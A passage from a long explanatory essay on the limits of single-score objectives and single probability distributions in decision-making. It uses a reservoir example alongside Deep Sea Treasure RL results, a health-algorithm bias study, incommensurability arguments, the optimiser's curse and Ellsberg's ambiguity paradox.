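The graph for Wald's theorem shows why, if we put supply and safety on the axes instead of dry and wet years. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. A higher sum moves the line up and to the right, so the best policy is the last point the line touches. The line joining "keep full" and "keep low" passes through 55 and 55. "Keep half full" lies below it, at 50 and 50, so whatever the weights, the moving line passes that point before it reaches the farther of the two extremes.

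A weighted sum can therefore select policies only where the Pareto front bulges outwards or is straight, not where it dents inwards. If "keep half full" scored 60 on both objectives, it would lie beyond the line between the extremes and would have the highest weighted sum for any *w* between about 0.43 and 0.57.

Dents appear when the first step away from an extreme is a worse trade than the second. Moving from "keep full" to "keep half full" loses 40 points of supply and gains 30 of safety. Moving on to "keep low" loses 30 points of supply and gains 40 of safety. If a point of safety is always worth the same amount of supply, then whenever the first move is worth making, the second is too.

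### Deep Sea Treasure

In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008), Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued that adding goals into one score is a fundamental limitation for learning systems, and they published three test problems with known Pareto fronts. In the best known, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine starts in the top left corner of a small grid and looks for one of ten treasures on the sea floor. Its two objectives are to find a valuable treasure and to take few steps. The nearest treasure is one step away and worth 1, and the farthest is 19 steps away and worth 124. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal.

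Suppose a designer merges the objectives by subtracting *c* points for each step. The nearest treasure then scores 1 − *c* and the farthest scores 124 − 19*c*. Both score about −5.8 when *c* is about 6.83, while a treasure worth 50 that lies 14 steps away scores about −45.7. The farthest treasure scores highest when *c* is below about 6.83 and the nearest when *c* is above it, and none of the other eight scores highest at any value of *c*.

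Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a learning submarine, using weights across the whole range. They compared the weighted sum with the Chebyshev score, which takes how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps only the largest result. The option with the lowest score wins. If the ideal for the dam is 90 on both objectives and the weights are equal, "keep full" and "keep low" each score 0.5 × 70 = 35, while "keep half full" scores 0.5 × 40 = 20 and wins. It wins for any weight on supply between about 0.36 and 0.64.

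Van Moffaert and colleagues compared the results by hypervolume, the area on the graph between the solutions found and a fixed bad point. The weighted sum averaged 762 and the Chebyshev score 938. The nearest and farthest treasures alone give exactly 762, which suggests that the weighted sum found only those two. All ten treasures would give 1,155, so the Chebyshev score covered a little under half of the area that the weighted sum missed.

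Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with eleven weightings and ten trials. They added Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of undominated results for each action instead of one total. Their hypervolumes are on a different scale because they discounted later rewards and used a different reference point.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.84 |
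|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev score | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

The weighted sum found two of the ten solutions but achieved 97 per cent of the possible hypervolume. A researcher who looked only at the hypervolume would hardly notice that eight solutions were missing.

The Chebyshev result is surprising because Van Moffaert and colleagues claimed that their score could find solutions on a front of any shape. The score can rank a voyage to a middle treasure first once the voyage is complete. But the submarine learns step by step, adding the reward for each step to its estimate of what will follow. Unlike a weighted sum, a largest shortfall can't be split up in this way. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses a learner that also receives the rewards collected so far as an input, so its next move can depend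 on them.

Deep Sea Treasure is an extreme case because its most valuable treasures are worth so much that the middle ones look poor beside them. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version with a similar grid, but with treasures that range from 0.7 to 23.7 and rise more slowly in value with distance. A weighted sum can then in principle find every solution. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) introduces a harder version with three objectives, in which a weighted sum would miss 9 of the 25 Pareto-optimal solutions because they lie in dents.

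A weighted sum can also do better than the Chebyshev score. Shah and Jeewa tried both in Four-Room, where the learner collects three kinds of object. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71, against 49 for the Chebyshev score, and found more solutions, although the paper's text and table give different counts. Nobody knows the true front for Four-Room, so we can't tell from these figures how much of it either method missed. In Xin and colleagues' translation networks, well-tuned weighted sums did as well as the specialised methods. Designers rarely know the shape of a front before they search for it, so they usually can't tell in advance whether a weighted sum will suit their problem.

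### Curved scores and coin tosses

A defender of single scores can reply that the problem comes from adding, not from using one number. Suppose the controller instead multiplies the dam's supply and safety scores and divides by 100. "Keep full" and "keep low" then score 18 each, and "keep half full" wins with 25. Multiplying makes a point of supply worth more when safety is high, so the trade-off between the two is no longer fixed.

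This reply is correct but incomplete. For any Pareto-optimal policy, we can write a single function that ranks it first. But the designer has to choose the function before seeing the options, and the submarine experiments show that a curved score is harder to learn from. Multi-attribute utility theory gives one way to justify the choice of function, if the council can answer the analyst's questions.

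Another reply is to keep the weighted sum but choose between policies at random. Tossing a coin each year between "keep full" and "keep low" averages 55 on each objective, so it dominates "keep half full", as it did with dry and wet years. Alternating the two policies gives the same averages without a coin. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) notes that such mixtures can produce every Pareto-optimal combination of averages from the policies that weighted sums can find. On this view, the dent appears only when mixtures are left out.

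However, no choice of weights makes the coin toss the single best option. With equal weights, "keep full", "keep low" and the coin toss all score 55, and with any other weights one of the extremes beats the coin toss. Somebody still has to decide that a balanced average is better than a lopsided one and set the odds to match. Also, no actual year scores 55 on both objectives, because in every year the town is either short of water or badly exposed to floods.

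### Averaging before or after valuing

Suppose the council values results by the product score. The coin toss is then better or worse than "keep half full" depending on whether we average before or after scoring. If we average the results first, the coin toss gives 55 and 55, which scores 30.25, higher than the 25 for "keep half full". If we score each year first, the coin toss scores 18 whichever way it lands, so its average score is 18, lower than 25.

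A weighted sum gives the same answer whether outcomes are scored and then averaged or averaged and then scored, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With any curved score, the two answers can differ. Röpke and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, and who scores results by multiplying the two values. Treatment A has an even chance of being fully effective but very uncomfortable, (1, 0), or useless but comfortable, (0, 1). Treatment B is certain to give (0.45, 0.45).

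Treatment A has the higher average on each objective, 0.5 against 0.45, and the product of its averages is also higher, 0.25 against 0.2025. But a patient who has the treatment once gets one of A's possible results, not their average. Both of those results have a product of 0, so A's expected utility is 0. B gives a utility of 0.2025 for certain, so this patient should choose B.

Averaging first makes sense when a good result on one occasion makes up for a bad result on another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a daily commute. Someone may want to balance cost and comfort over a year of journeys, or may want every journey to be tolerable, and these aims can require different policies. For the dam, spare water from one year may help in the next, but it does not make up for a house that has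 already flooded.

This problem also affects methods that keep objectives separate. A dominates B on average results, so a method that builds its Pareto front from averages would discard B before the patient saw it. Röpke and colleagues compare whole distributions instead. For A to dominate B, A must be no more likely than B to fall at or below any given pair of levels, and must be clearly better on at least one objective. Treatment A has a 50 per cent chance of being useless and B has none, so A doesn't dominate B and the patient sees both.

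For problems with two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove that their larger set contains the best policy for a broad class of cautious decision-makers, those for whom having more of one good never makes the other more valuable. The patient in their example falls outside this class, because under the product rule comfort is worth more when the treatment works. Treatment B stays in the set anyway, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will for every such patient. A larger set also gives the patient more options to read through.

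### Goals that come strictly first

Some preferences cannot be represented by any single score, linear or nonlinear. The standard example is lexicographic priority, as when the council ranks flood safety first and uses water supply only to break ties. A single number can reproduce this ranking if the scores are whole numbers, but not if they can take any value between 0 and 100, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954.

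Suppose some function *u* reproduced the ranking. At any safety level *s*, the council prefers a supply score of 100 to one of 0, so there is a gap between *u*(*s*, 0) and *u*(*s*, 100). The gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because the worst supply at a higher safety level still ranks above the best supply at a lower one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and no two gaps share one, so there must be at least as many fractions as safety levels. But the safety levels lie on a continuous scale, which has more points than there are fractions, so *u* can't exist.

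The theorem matters less for a machine, since computers store a limited number of digits. If the controller records safety to the nearest 0.01, a weight of just over 10,000 on safety is enough to rank policies with known results. But it is simpler to optimise twice. The controller first finds the highest safety score available, then looks for the most supply among the policies that reach it. This method doesn't need a combined score, and it chooses "keep low" for the dam.

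Few people want strict priority once they see its consequences. If safety came strictly first, a policy that scored 90.01 on safety and 0 on supply would beat "keep low", which scores 90 and 20, and the town would lose its water supply to gain 0.01 points of safety. People more often want enough safety, and then as much water as possible. If the council requires a safety score of at least 45, "keep half full" has the highest supply score of the policies that qualify, so a minimum can select the compromise that no weighted sum could. Van Moffaert and colleagues mention an earlier learning method that combines an order of priority with minimum levels in this way.

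Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue more generally that when people are uncertain or disagree, setting limits can be more robust than maximising a number within them. They cite the law, which mostly forbids things, and accept that one number may be sufficient for a robot vacuum cleaner. But limits are also partly arbitrary. If the council had required 51 instead of 45, only "keep low" would have qualified.

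### What a total hides

With equal weights, "keep full" and "keep low" both total 55. A council that received only the totals would think it had nothing to decide, even though "keep full" risks a flood and "keep low" risks a drought.

According to Hayes and colleagues, designers usually choose weights by trial and error. They assign a reward or penalty to each kind of event, train the system, watch what it does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They then stop, without learning how much better other weights might have been. In one case, engineers used a single reward to train a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly, with acceptable results. Researchers who later studied the same task tried several scoring formulas and found better policies.

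The right weights are hard to guess because results don't change in proportion to them. Doubling the reward for electricity from a hydroelectric dam doesn't double the electricity. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers are left to guess both what a government or a town wants and which weights will achieve it. If people could see the possible results side by side, they could choose one directly.

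Merging rewards also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot has learned only a total, its designers can find out that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451, but not why. If it has learned the objectives separately, they may find that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 per cent. They can then ask whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which would mean correcting the estimate, or gave that risk too much weight, which would mean changing a value judgement.

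Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes planning software for driverless cars that scores each possible path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios until the car drives well. Wang observes that the weights also divide risk among road users, yet nobody defends that division as fair.

A single score needn't hide the alternatives, however, if its weights are set openly. Wang also describes work by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel. A wider search reaches sicker patients and reduces differences between regions, but the organs must travel further. The researchers used historical American records to simulate hundreds of possible rules and plotted the results, including total deaths and regional differences in access. One type of rule ranks patients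 by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, which is an ordinary weighted score. Choosing the size of the penalty is still a value judgement, but policy-makers can compare the simulated results for each size before they choose.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems use software to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program was meant to help people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. This cost is a sum of operations, appointments and drugs, each weighted by its price.

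The program didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about as well for Black patients as for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, and in that group Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients.

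Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

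The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in a national sample of about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. After the study appeared, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the program, to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it.

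The repaired program still ranked patients by a single number, so the case doesn't show that such software needs several objectives. The original program's main fault was a poor choice of target, and a designer can make that mistake just as easily with each of several objectives. The program worked well when measured by cost, so that measure didn't reveal the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found it only because they had a separate measure of health to compare with the score.

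### Goals with no common measure

All these losses could in principle come from bad design. Some philosophers think there is a deeper problem, because certain options have no correct rate of exchange between them. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, presents the philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument for this view, which works like the earlier choice between the military and the priesthood. A diner tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. If the two had been equal, the cream would have put the pie ahead. So the plain pie is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the sorbet.

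Philosophers disagree about what to call this relation. Wang calls the options incommensurable. Chang uses that word only for things that lack a common unit, and says that the pie and the sorbet are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She points out that people compare things without a common unit all the time, as when they judge that falling in love is better than watching television. Below, "incommensurable" has Wang's meaning.

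One might object that the diner just doesn't know which dessert is tastier. Chang replies that the diner has tasted both and is the authority on how they taste, so there is nothing left to find out. This reply is persuasive for desserts but less so for the dam. A council can be mistaken about how bad a flood would be or how much it ought to care, so its hesitation may well come from ignorance.

Wang argues that neither weighted sums nor Pareto methods can represent incommensurable options. A weighted sum either ranks one option above the other or scores them as equal. At equal weights, "keep full" and "keep low" tie at 55, but one more point of supply raises "keep full" to 55.5, and it wins. Because such a small gain breaks the tie, the options fail the small-improvement test for incommensurability, which means the weighted sum had scored them as equal.

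Dominance passes the test, since "keep full" at 91 and 20 still doesn't dominate "keep low". Wang objects that dominance leaves too many pairs unranked. It can't rank preventing the Holocaust against having a piece of cake, because each option has something the other lacks. It also doesn't distinguish two baskets of fruit that a shopper finds exactly equal from two that the shopper can't compare. A system that treats all these pairs alike can't identify which of its choices are hard.

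Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random between incommensurable options, or may have deliberated until a preference formed. Wang points out that the record of the choice is the same in all three cases. A system that learns from people's choices by fitting weights to such records may therefore infer a rate at which the traveller trades price against architecture, even if the traveller never had one.

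Although a single weighted sum can't represent incommensurability, a collection of them can, like the sets of utility functions that decision theorists use. Wang's own proposal gives the system several sets of weights, each a permissible way to balance the goals, and counts one option as better only if it scores higher under every set. Suppose the council accepts any weight on supply from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, "keep low" beats "keep full" by 62 to 48, but at 0.6 "keep full" wins, so the system reports a hard choice. It would still do so if "keep full" gained one more point of supply. But "keep full" beats a policy that scores 91 on supply and 0 on safety at every weight in the range, so the system can rank a pair that dominance couldn't.

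Even with such a collection, a system that lists only the best option under each score would leave out "Keep half full", which scores 50 at every weight and is never the best of the three. The designer would also need to include some curved scores. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it.

A minority of philosophers hold that there is always a correct ranking, and that hard choices are hard only because we don't know it. If they are right, a designer could assign probabilities to the possible weights and average over them. For weighted sums, this is equivalent to using a single weight. Equal chances of 0.4 and 0.6 give the same totals as 0.5, so the smallest improvement would again decide between "keep full" and "keep low". Others, including Broome, think that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On that view, as the pie improves, there is no exact point at which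 it becomes better than the sorbet. A set of weightings may still be a good model of this vagueness, with each weighting representing one way to make "better" precise.

A more practical objection is that a system eventually has to act. Although Spizzirri (2026) accepts in *The Specification Trap* that values are often incommensurable, he argues that Pareto methods only postpone the weighing, since acting still requires hidden weights, an arbitrary pick or a person's decision. This is true, but postponing the choice limits what it commits people to. A council that chooses "keep full" over "keep low" after seeing both has made one decision about one dam, whereas a designer who sets the weight at 0.6 in advance has also decided every later case in which supply and safety conflict, including cases nobody has imagined.

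Wang concedes that people have relied for decades on ordinary software that can't recognise a hard choice, and seem content with it. It would also be dangerous for a car to hand every hard choice to a person, because it has to choose its path many times a minute. Wang therefore suggests looking for hard choices mainly where decisions are infrequent and there is time to think about them. The dam's operating policy is a good candidate, since the council can take weeks to settle it.

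## What is lost when one probability distribution is assumed?

A council that has decided how much water supply and flood safety matter must still judge how likely a dry year is. The columns of the dam table again represent a dry year and a wet year, and the scores are utilities. If *p* is the probability of a dry year, the expected utility is 20 + 70*p* for "keep full" and 90 − 70*p* for "keep low". "Keep half full" is never the best option, so the controller fills the reservoir when *p* is above 0.5 and keeps it low when *p* is below 0.5.

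### When the probability is wrong

Suppose the controller uses a probability of 0.55 for a dry year, but the true probability is 0.3. It keeps the reservoir full and calculates an average score of 58.5. The actual average is 20 + 70 × 0.3 = 41, while a low reservoir would have averaged 69.

A larger error can be harmless. If the controller assumes a probability of 0.9 and the true value is 0.6, the predicted average is 83 and the actual average is 62. But 62 is still the best average available, because the same policy is best for any probability above 0.5. Choosing the wrong policy also loses little when both probabilities are close to that threshold. For example, a controller that assumes 0.51 when the true value is 0.49 loses only 1.4 points.

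A council that sees only the chosen policy can't tell these cases apart. In *A New Ethical Principle for Analysts Who Use Models* (2021), Davis, a policy analyst at RAND, argues that analysts have a duty to show how their results change when several uncertain or disputed assumptions vary at once, and to suggest ways of hedging. He wants this in the first chart that officials see, because they may lose interest if it comes after a single base case. For the dam, the chart would show the expected scores crossing at 0.5, and the council would only have to judge whether the true value is above or below that. Davis admits that officials have often associated talk of uncertainty with paralysis.

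In *Is it Ethical to Use a Single Probability Density Function?*, Lempert, Groves and Fischbach (2013) argue that deep uncertainty and competing values make the usual quantitative methods hard to combine with ethical reasoning about climate change. Davis, like Lempert, helped to develop the alternatives he recommends.

### Learned forecasts in changed conditions

A system that learns its probabilities from data also learns how common each event was when the data were collected. Suppose a network learns to forecast dry years from a period in which 55 per cent of years were dry. Its forecasts are well calibrated, so years given a 70 per cent chance of being dry are dry 70 per cent of the time. The climate then becomes wetter and only 30 per cent of years are dry, but the early signs of a dry year remain as informative as before.

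A forecast of 70 per cent corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. The general odds of a dry year have fallen from 55:45 to 30:70, which is about 35 per cent of their former value. By Bayes' rule, the forecast odds should fall by the same factor, to about 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45 per cent. But the network still forecasts 70 per cent, so the controller fills the reservoir when it should keep it low. Testing the network on more data from the old climate would not reveal the fault.

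Engineers who know the new frequency of dry years can make this correction themselves and still use one distribution. They can't if the relationship between the early signs and dry years has also changed. A mismatch can also make a system too cautious, as with the overly wide ensembles of AIFS ENS, ECMWF's learned weather model.

### The optimiser's curse

When a system picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value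 by about 0.85 on average.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler report that when the three true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two units apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. The original paper gave average disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. Searching more options makes the curse worse. The highest of 100 estimates for worthless options averages about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

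The dam operator can suffer from the curse with only two policies. Suppose the true probability of a dry year is 0.5, and the operator's estimate is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.65, so it is right on average. The operator keeps the reservoir full if the estimate is 0.65 and low if it is 0.35. In both cases the operator expects an average of 65.5, but either policy actually averages 55.

Analysts can correct for this by treating each estimate as evidence about an option's value and combining it with a prior for how good such options usually are. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which draws on a whole group of options to judge each one, and that a similar paper did the same a year later.

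The simplest version of this correction uses the same formula as the Kalman filter. If the true values of the options vary around zero with a variance of 1, and the estimates have an error variance of 1, the analyst should halve every estimate. When some estimates are less accurate than others, the correction can change the ranking. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.0.

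With the right prior, the average disappointment is zero. The optimiser's curse is therefore a reason to distrust the highest score, but the remedy is to add a probability distribution, not to give one up. The remedy depends on that distribution. If the three options are worthless but the analyst assumes that their values vary with a variance of 4, the estimates shrink by only a fifth, and the best-looking option still seems worth about 0.68.

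### Choosing without probabilities

Some rules avoid the problem of wrong probabilities by using no probabilities. Maximin, which Abraham Wald studied, chooses the option whose worst result is best. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, measures how far each result falls short of the best that any option could have achieved in the same state. This shortfall is called regret, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the dam example, the best available score is 90 in either kind of year.

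| Policy | Worst score | Regret in a dry year | Regret in a wet year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full | 20 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Keep low | 20 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Keep half full | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

"Keep half full" wins under both rules because its worst score is higher (50 versus 20) and its largest regret is smaller (40 versus 70). However, no single probability makes it the best policy.

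This result depends on choosing among the three fixed policies. A coin toss between "keep full" and "keep low" averages 55 in each kind of year, as before, and has a regret of 35. The toss beats "keep half full" under both rules if the operator judges it by these averages. On the square-root utility scale, "keep half full" is again the better choice.

Both rules can sacrifice a lot to avoid a slightly worse result. Suppose a fourth policy scores 89 in a dry year and 49 in a wet one. Maximin still favors keeping the reservoir half full, which gives up 39 points in a dry year to gain one in a wet year. Minimax regret favors the same policy because the new policy's largest regret, 41, is higher than the half-full policy's. An operator with good evidence that nearly every year will be dry would find that choice hard to defend.

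Adding an option can also change which of the existing options minimax regret selects, even if the new one is not selected. Suppose a new scheme would score 130 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one. The largest regrets become 70 for "keep full", 80 for "keep half full", 90 for the new scheme and 110 for "keep low". The rule does not select the new scheme, but its selection changes to "keep full".

### Ellsberg's urn

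An operator usually knows something about the chances of a dry year, though perhaps not enough to give an exact probability. Daniel Ellsberg studied choices of this kind in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The player chooses between bets that pay $100 depending on the color of one ball drawn from it.

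| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bet A has a one-in-three chance of winning, while the chance for bet B could be anything from zero to two in three. Bet D has a two-in-three chance, while the chance for bet C could be anything from one in three to certainty. Many people prefer A to B and D to C, choosing the bet with the known chance in both cases.

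No probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black. The chance of winning is P(red) + P(yellow) for C and P(black) + P(yellow) for D, so preferring D to C implies that black is more likely than red. A curved utility function doesn't remove the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since C and D are the same bets as A and B except that both also pay $100 on yellow.

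Ellsberg considered these choices deliberate and orderly. Savage himself made such choices when tested in 1958 and kept to them after reflection. In their research review, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), Machina and Siniscalchi describe similar results among students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. In one experiment, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20 to 50 per cent. Choices that broke the sure-thing principle were most common at 33 per cent, where it is hardest to tell whether the known or the unknown chance is greater.

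The effect becomes much weaker, though it doesn't disappear, when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two bets. People may also prefer the unknown chance. Ellsberg expected that many would rather bet on one colour from an urn with ten colours in unknown proportions than accept a known 10 per cent chance, because the unknown chance might be much higher.

### Keeping a set of distributions

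A player who can't settle on one distribution for the urn can keep all those that fit the evidence. Every distribution in this set gives red a probability of one third, while black can have any probability from zero to two thirds and yellow has the rest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such sets in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). It calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, keeps the lowest, and chooses the option for which this lowest value is highest:

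*V*(*a*) = min<sub>*P* in *C*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*),

where *C* is the set of distributions. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the four bets have these values:

- A is worth 1/3 under every distribution.
- B is worth 0, because the urn might contain no black balls.
- C is worth 1/3, because it might contain no yellow balls.
- D is worth 2/3 under every distribution.

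The rule therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. It reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set contains one distribution, and to maximin when the set contains every possible distribution.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. They kept completeness, transitivity and continuity but weakened independence, so that mixing two options with a third must preserve their ranking only if the third has the same value in every state. They also required a random mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 under the rule. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/2 chance of winning if the ball isn't red, so the mixture is worth 1/3. The mixture is better because its chance of winning doesn't depend on how many of the 60 balls are black.

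For the dam, suppose the evidence allows any probability of a dry year from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest expected utility of "keep full" is 20 + 70 × 0.4 = 48, at a probability of 0.4. "Keep low" also has a lowest value of 48, at 0.6. "Keep half full" has 50 throughout, so it is the best option under the rule. If the range is only 0.45 to 0.55, the lowest values for "keep full" and "keep low" rise to 51.5, and they tie as the best options. "Keep half full" is best only if the range extends below about 0.43 and above about 0.57.

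Somebody therefore has to set the width of the range by judging which distributions are reasonable, even when the range comes from a disagreement between two hydrologists or the margin of error in a rainfall record. The exact ends of the range are as hard to justify as an exact single probability.

Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. It takes a weighted average of an option's expected utility under a best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the set, with more weight on the estimate when the person is more confident in it. Suppose the operator's best estimate is 0.5 and the range is 0.4 to 0.6. "Keep full" scores 55 on the estimate and 48 at worst, so it beats "keep half full" if the weight on the estimate is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

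Other rules give some weight to the best case. In the urn, a player who gives two thirds of the weight to the worst distribution and one third to the best values a bet on black at 2/9. So does a player who looks only at the worst case but is sure that black has a probability of at least 2/9. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that these two players make the same choices throughout Ellsberg's example. An observer therefore can't always tell from people's choices whether they are very unsure or merely cautious.

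### Are Ellsberg's choices a mistake?

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who admitted that he was tempted to make these choices himself, gave what became the standard argument against them. Suppose a player who prefers A to B and D to C tosses a fair coin to decide which of two bets to hold. If the bets are A and D, exactly one of them wins whichever ball is drawn, so the chance of winning is one half. The same is true of B and C. The player prefers both A and D to their alternatives, but tossing a coin between A and D gives no better chance of winning than tossing one between B and C.

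Kloumann and Tygert use a similar example to reach the opposite conclusion, that algorithms that work around people shouldn't assume that people reduce uncertainty to one number. A player chooses between a 95 per cent chance of winning a large prize and a 90 + *x* per cent chance, where *x* is an unknown whole number from 0 to 10. In a separate choice, with the same *x*, the options are 95 per cent and 100 − *x* per cent. If a coin decides which choice counts, taking the unknown chance both times also gives a 95 per cent chance overall, but many people still want the known chance both times.

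Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, both coin tosses are worth one half, as Raiffa claims. The rule is still consistent, because it allows an uncertain bet to become more valuable when combined with another that offsets it. Raiffa's argument works only for someone who already accepts the disputed independence axiom, under which combining bets can't have this effect. The coin toss is also irrelevant to a player who can bet on only one side.

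In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people misapply a sensible habit of avoiding bets with unknown odds when an opponent could rig them. A player who carries this habit into a laboratory will avoid the unknown mixture even though nobody has rigged it. This could explain the choices without changing expected utility theory, but it also implies that caution is right when an opponent really can influence the odds.

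### Plans that reverse

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that using sets of distributions causes worse problems once evidence arrives. We can see why by giving Ellsberg's player a chance to learn something. The player wins $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the player wins $100 by correctly naming its colour, red or black. Before the draw, planning to name red is the same as bet C, and planning to name black is the same as bet D. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, planning to name black is better because its lowest probability of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for red.

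Now somebody draws the ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The player updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. If the urn has no black balls, the ball must be red. If it has 60 black balls, the ball is red with probability one third and black with probability two thirds. Across the set, the probability of red is at least one third, while the probability of black could be zero, so the player now wants to name red. The player has therefore abandoned the original plan, even though that plan could only matter if the ball wasn't yellow.

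This can cost money. Suppose the player holds bet C and pays $5 to swap it for D. If the ball is yellow, the player wins $100 but has wasted $5. If it isn't, D is now just a bet on black, and the player pays another $5 to swap it for a bet on red. Either way, the player is worse off than if they had kept C.

A player who foresees the switch may prefer not to hear the news. The player will name red after hearing it but can name black otherwise. If each dollar has the same value, the plan to name red is worth $33 in advance and the plan to name black is worth $67. The player would therefore pay up to about $33 to avoid free information. For someone with a single distribution, free information can never lower the expected utility of choosing.

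The player could also make a plan and stick to it. In their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this makes choices depend on sunk costs. Suppose the player can buy the right to the $100 payment on yellow. A player who has bought it plans to name black, as in bet D, while one who hasn't plans to name red, as in bet A. Once both hear that the ball isn't yellow, the payment on yellow is worthless and they face the same choice, yet they name different colours.

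Defenders can reply that the payment on yellow was a hedge when the player made the plan, so it made sense to plan around it. A controller can also store a plan more reliably than a person can. Storing a plan resembles Thornley's policy, under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids losses by remembering the options it has refused. Both have the drawback that two controllers with the same evidence and the same remaining options may act differently.

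Another solution is to allow only sets that cannot cause reversals. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out the condition in 2003. In the urn example, it requires adding every combination of a possible chance of yellow with a possible chance of red if the ball is not yellow. But the enlarged set then includes a distribution in which red is certain, although the player knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. The value of D falls from 2/3 to 0, while C stays at 1/3, so the player no longer prefers D, which is the choice the set was meant to explain.

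Al-Najjar and Weinstein say their criticism doesn't cover minimax regret or theories that leave some options unranked. The criticism is also weaker if the operator must choose a policy for the whole year and gets no useful information during that time. A controller that resets its gates after every weather report is more exposed to it, because it can change its plan many times.

### Turning down certain money

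*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Adam Elga, 2010) argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets, offered one immediately after the other. Applied to the dam, one bet loses $10 if the year is dry and wins $15 if it is wet. The other wins $15 if it is dry and loses $10 if it is wet. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain.

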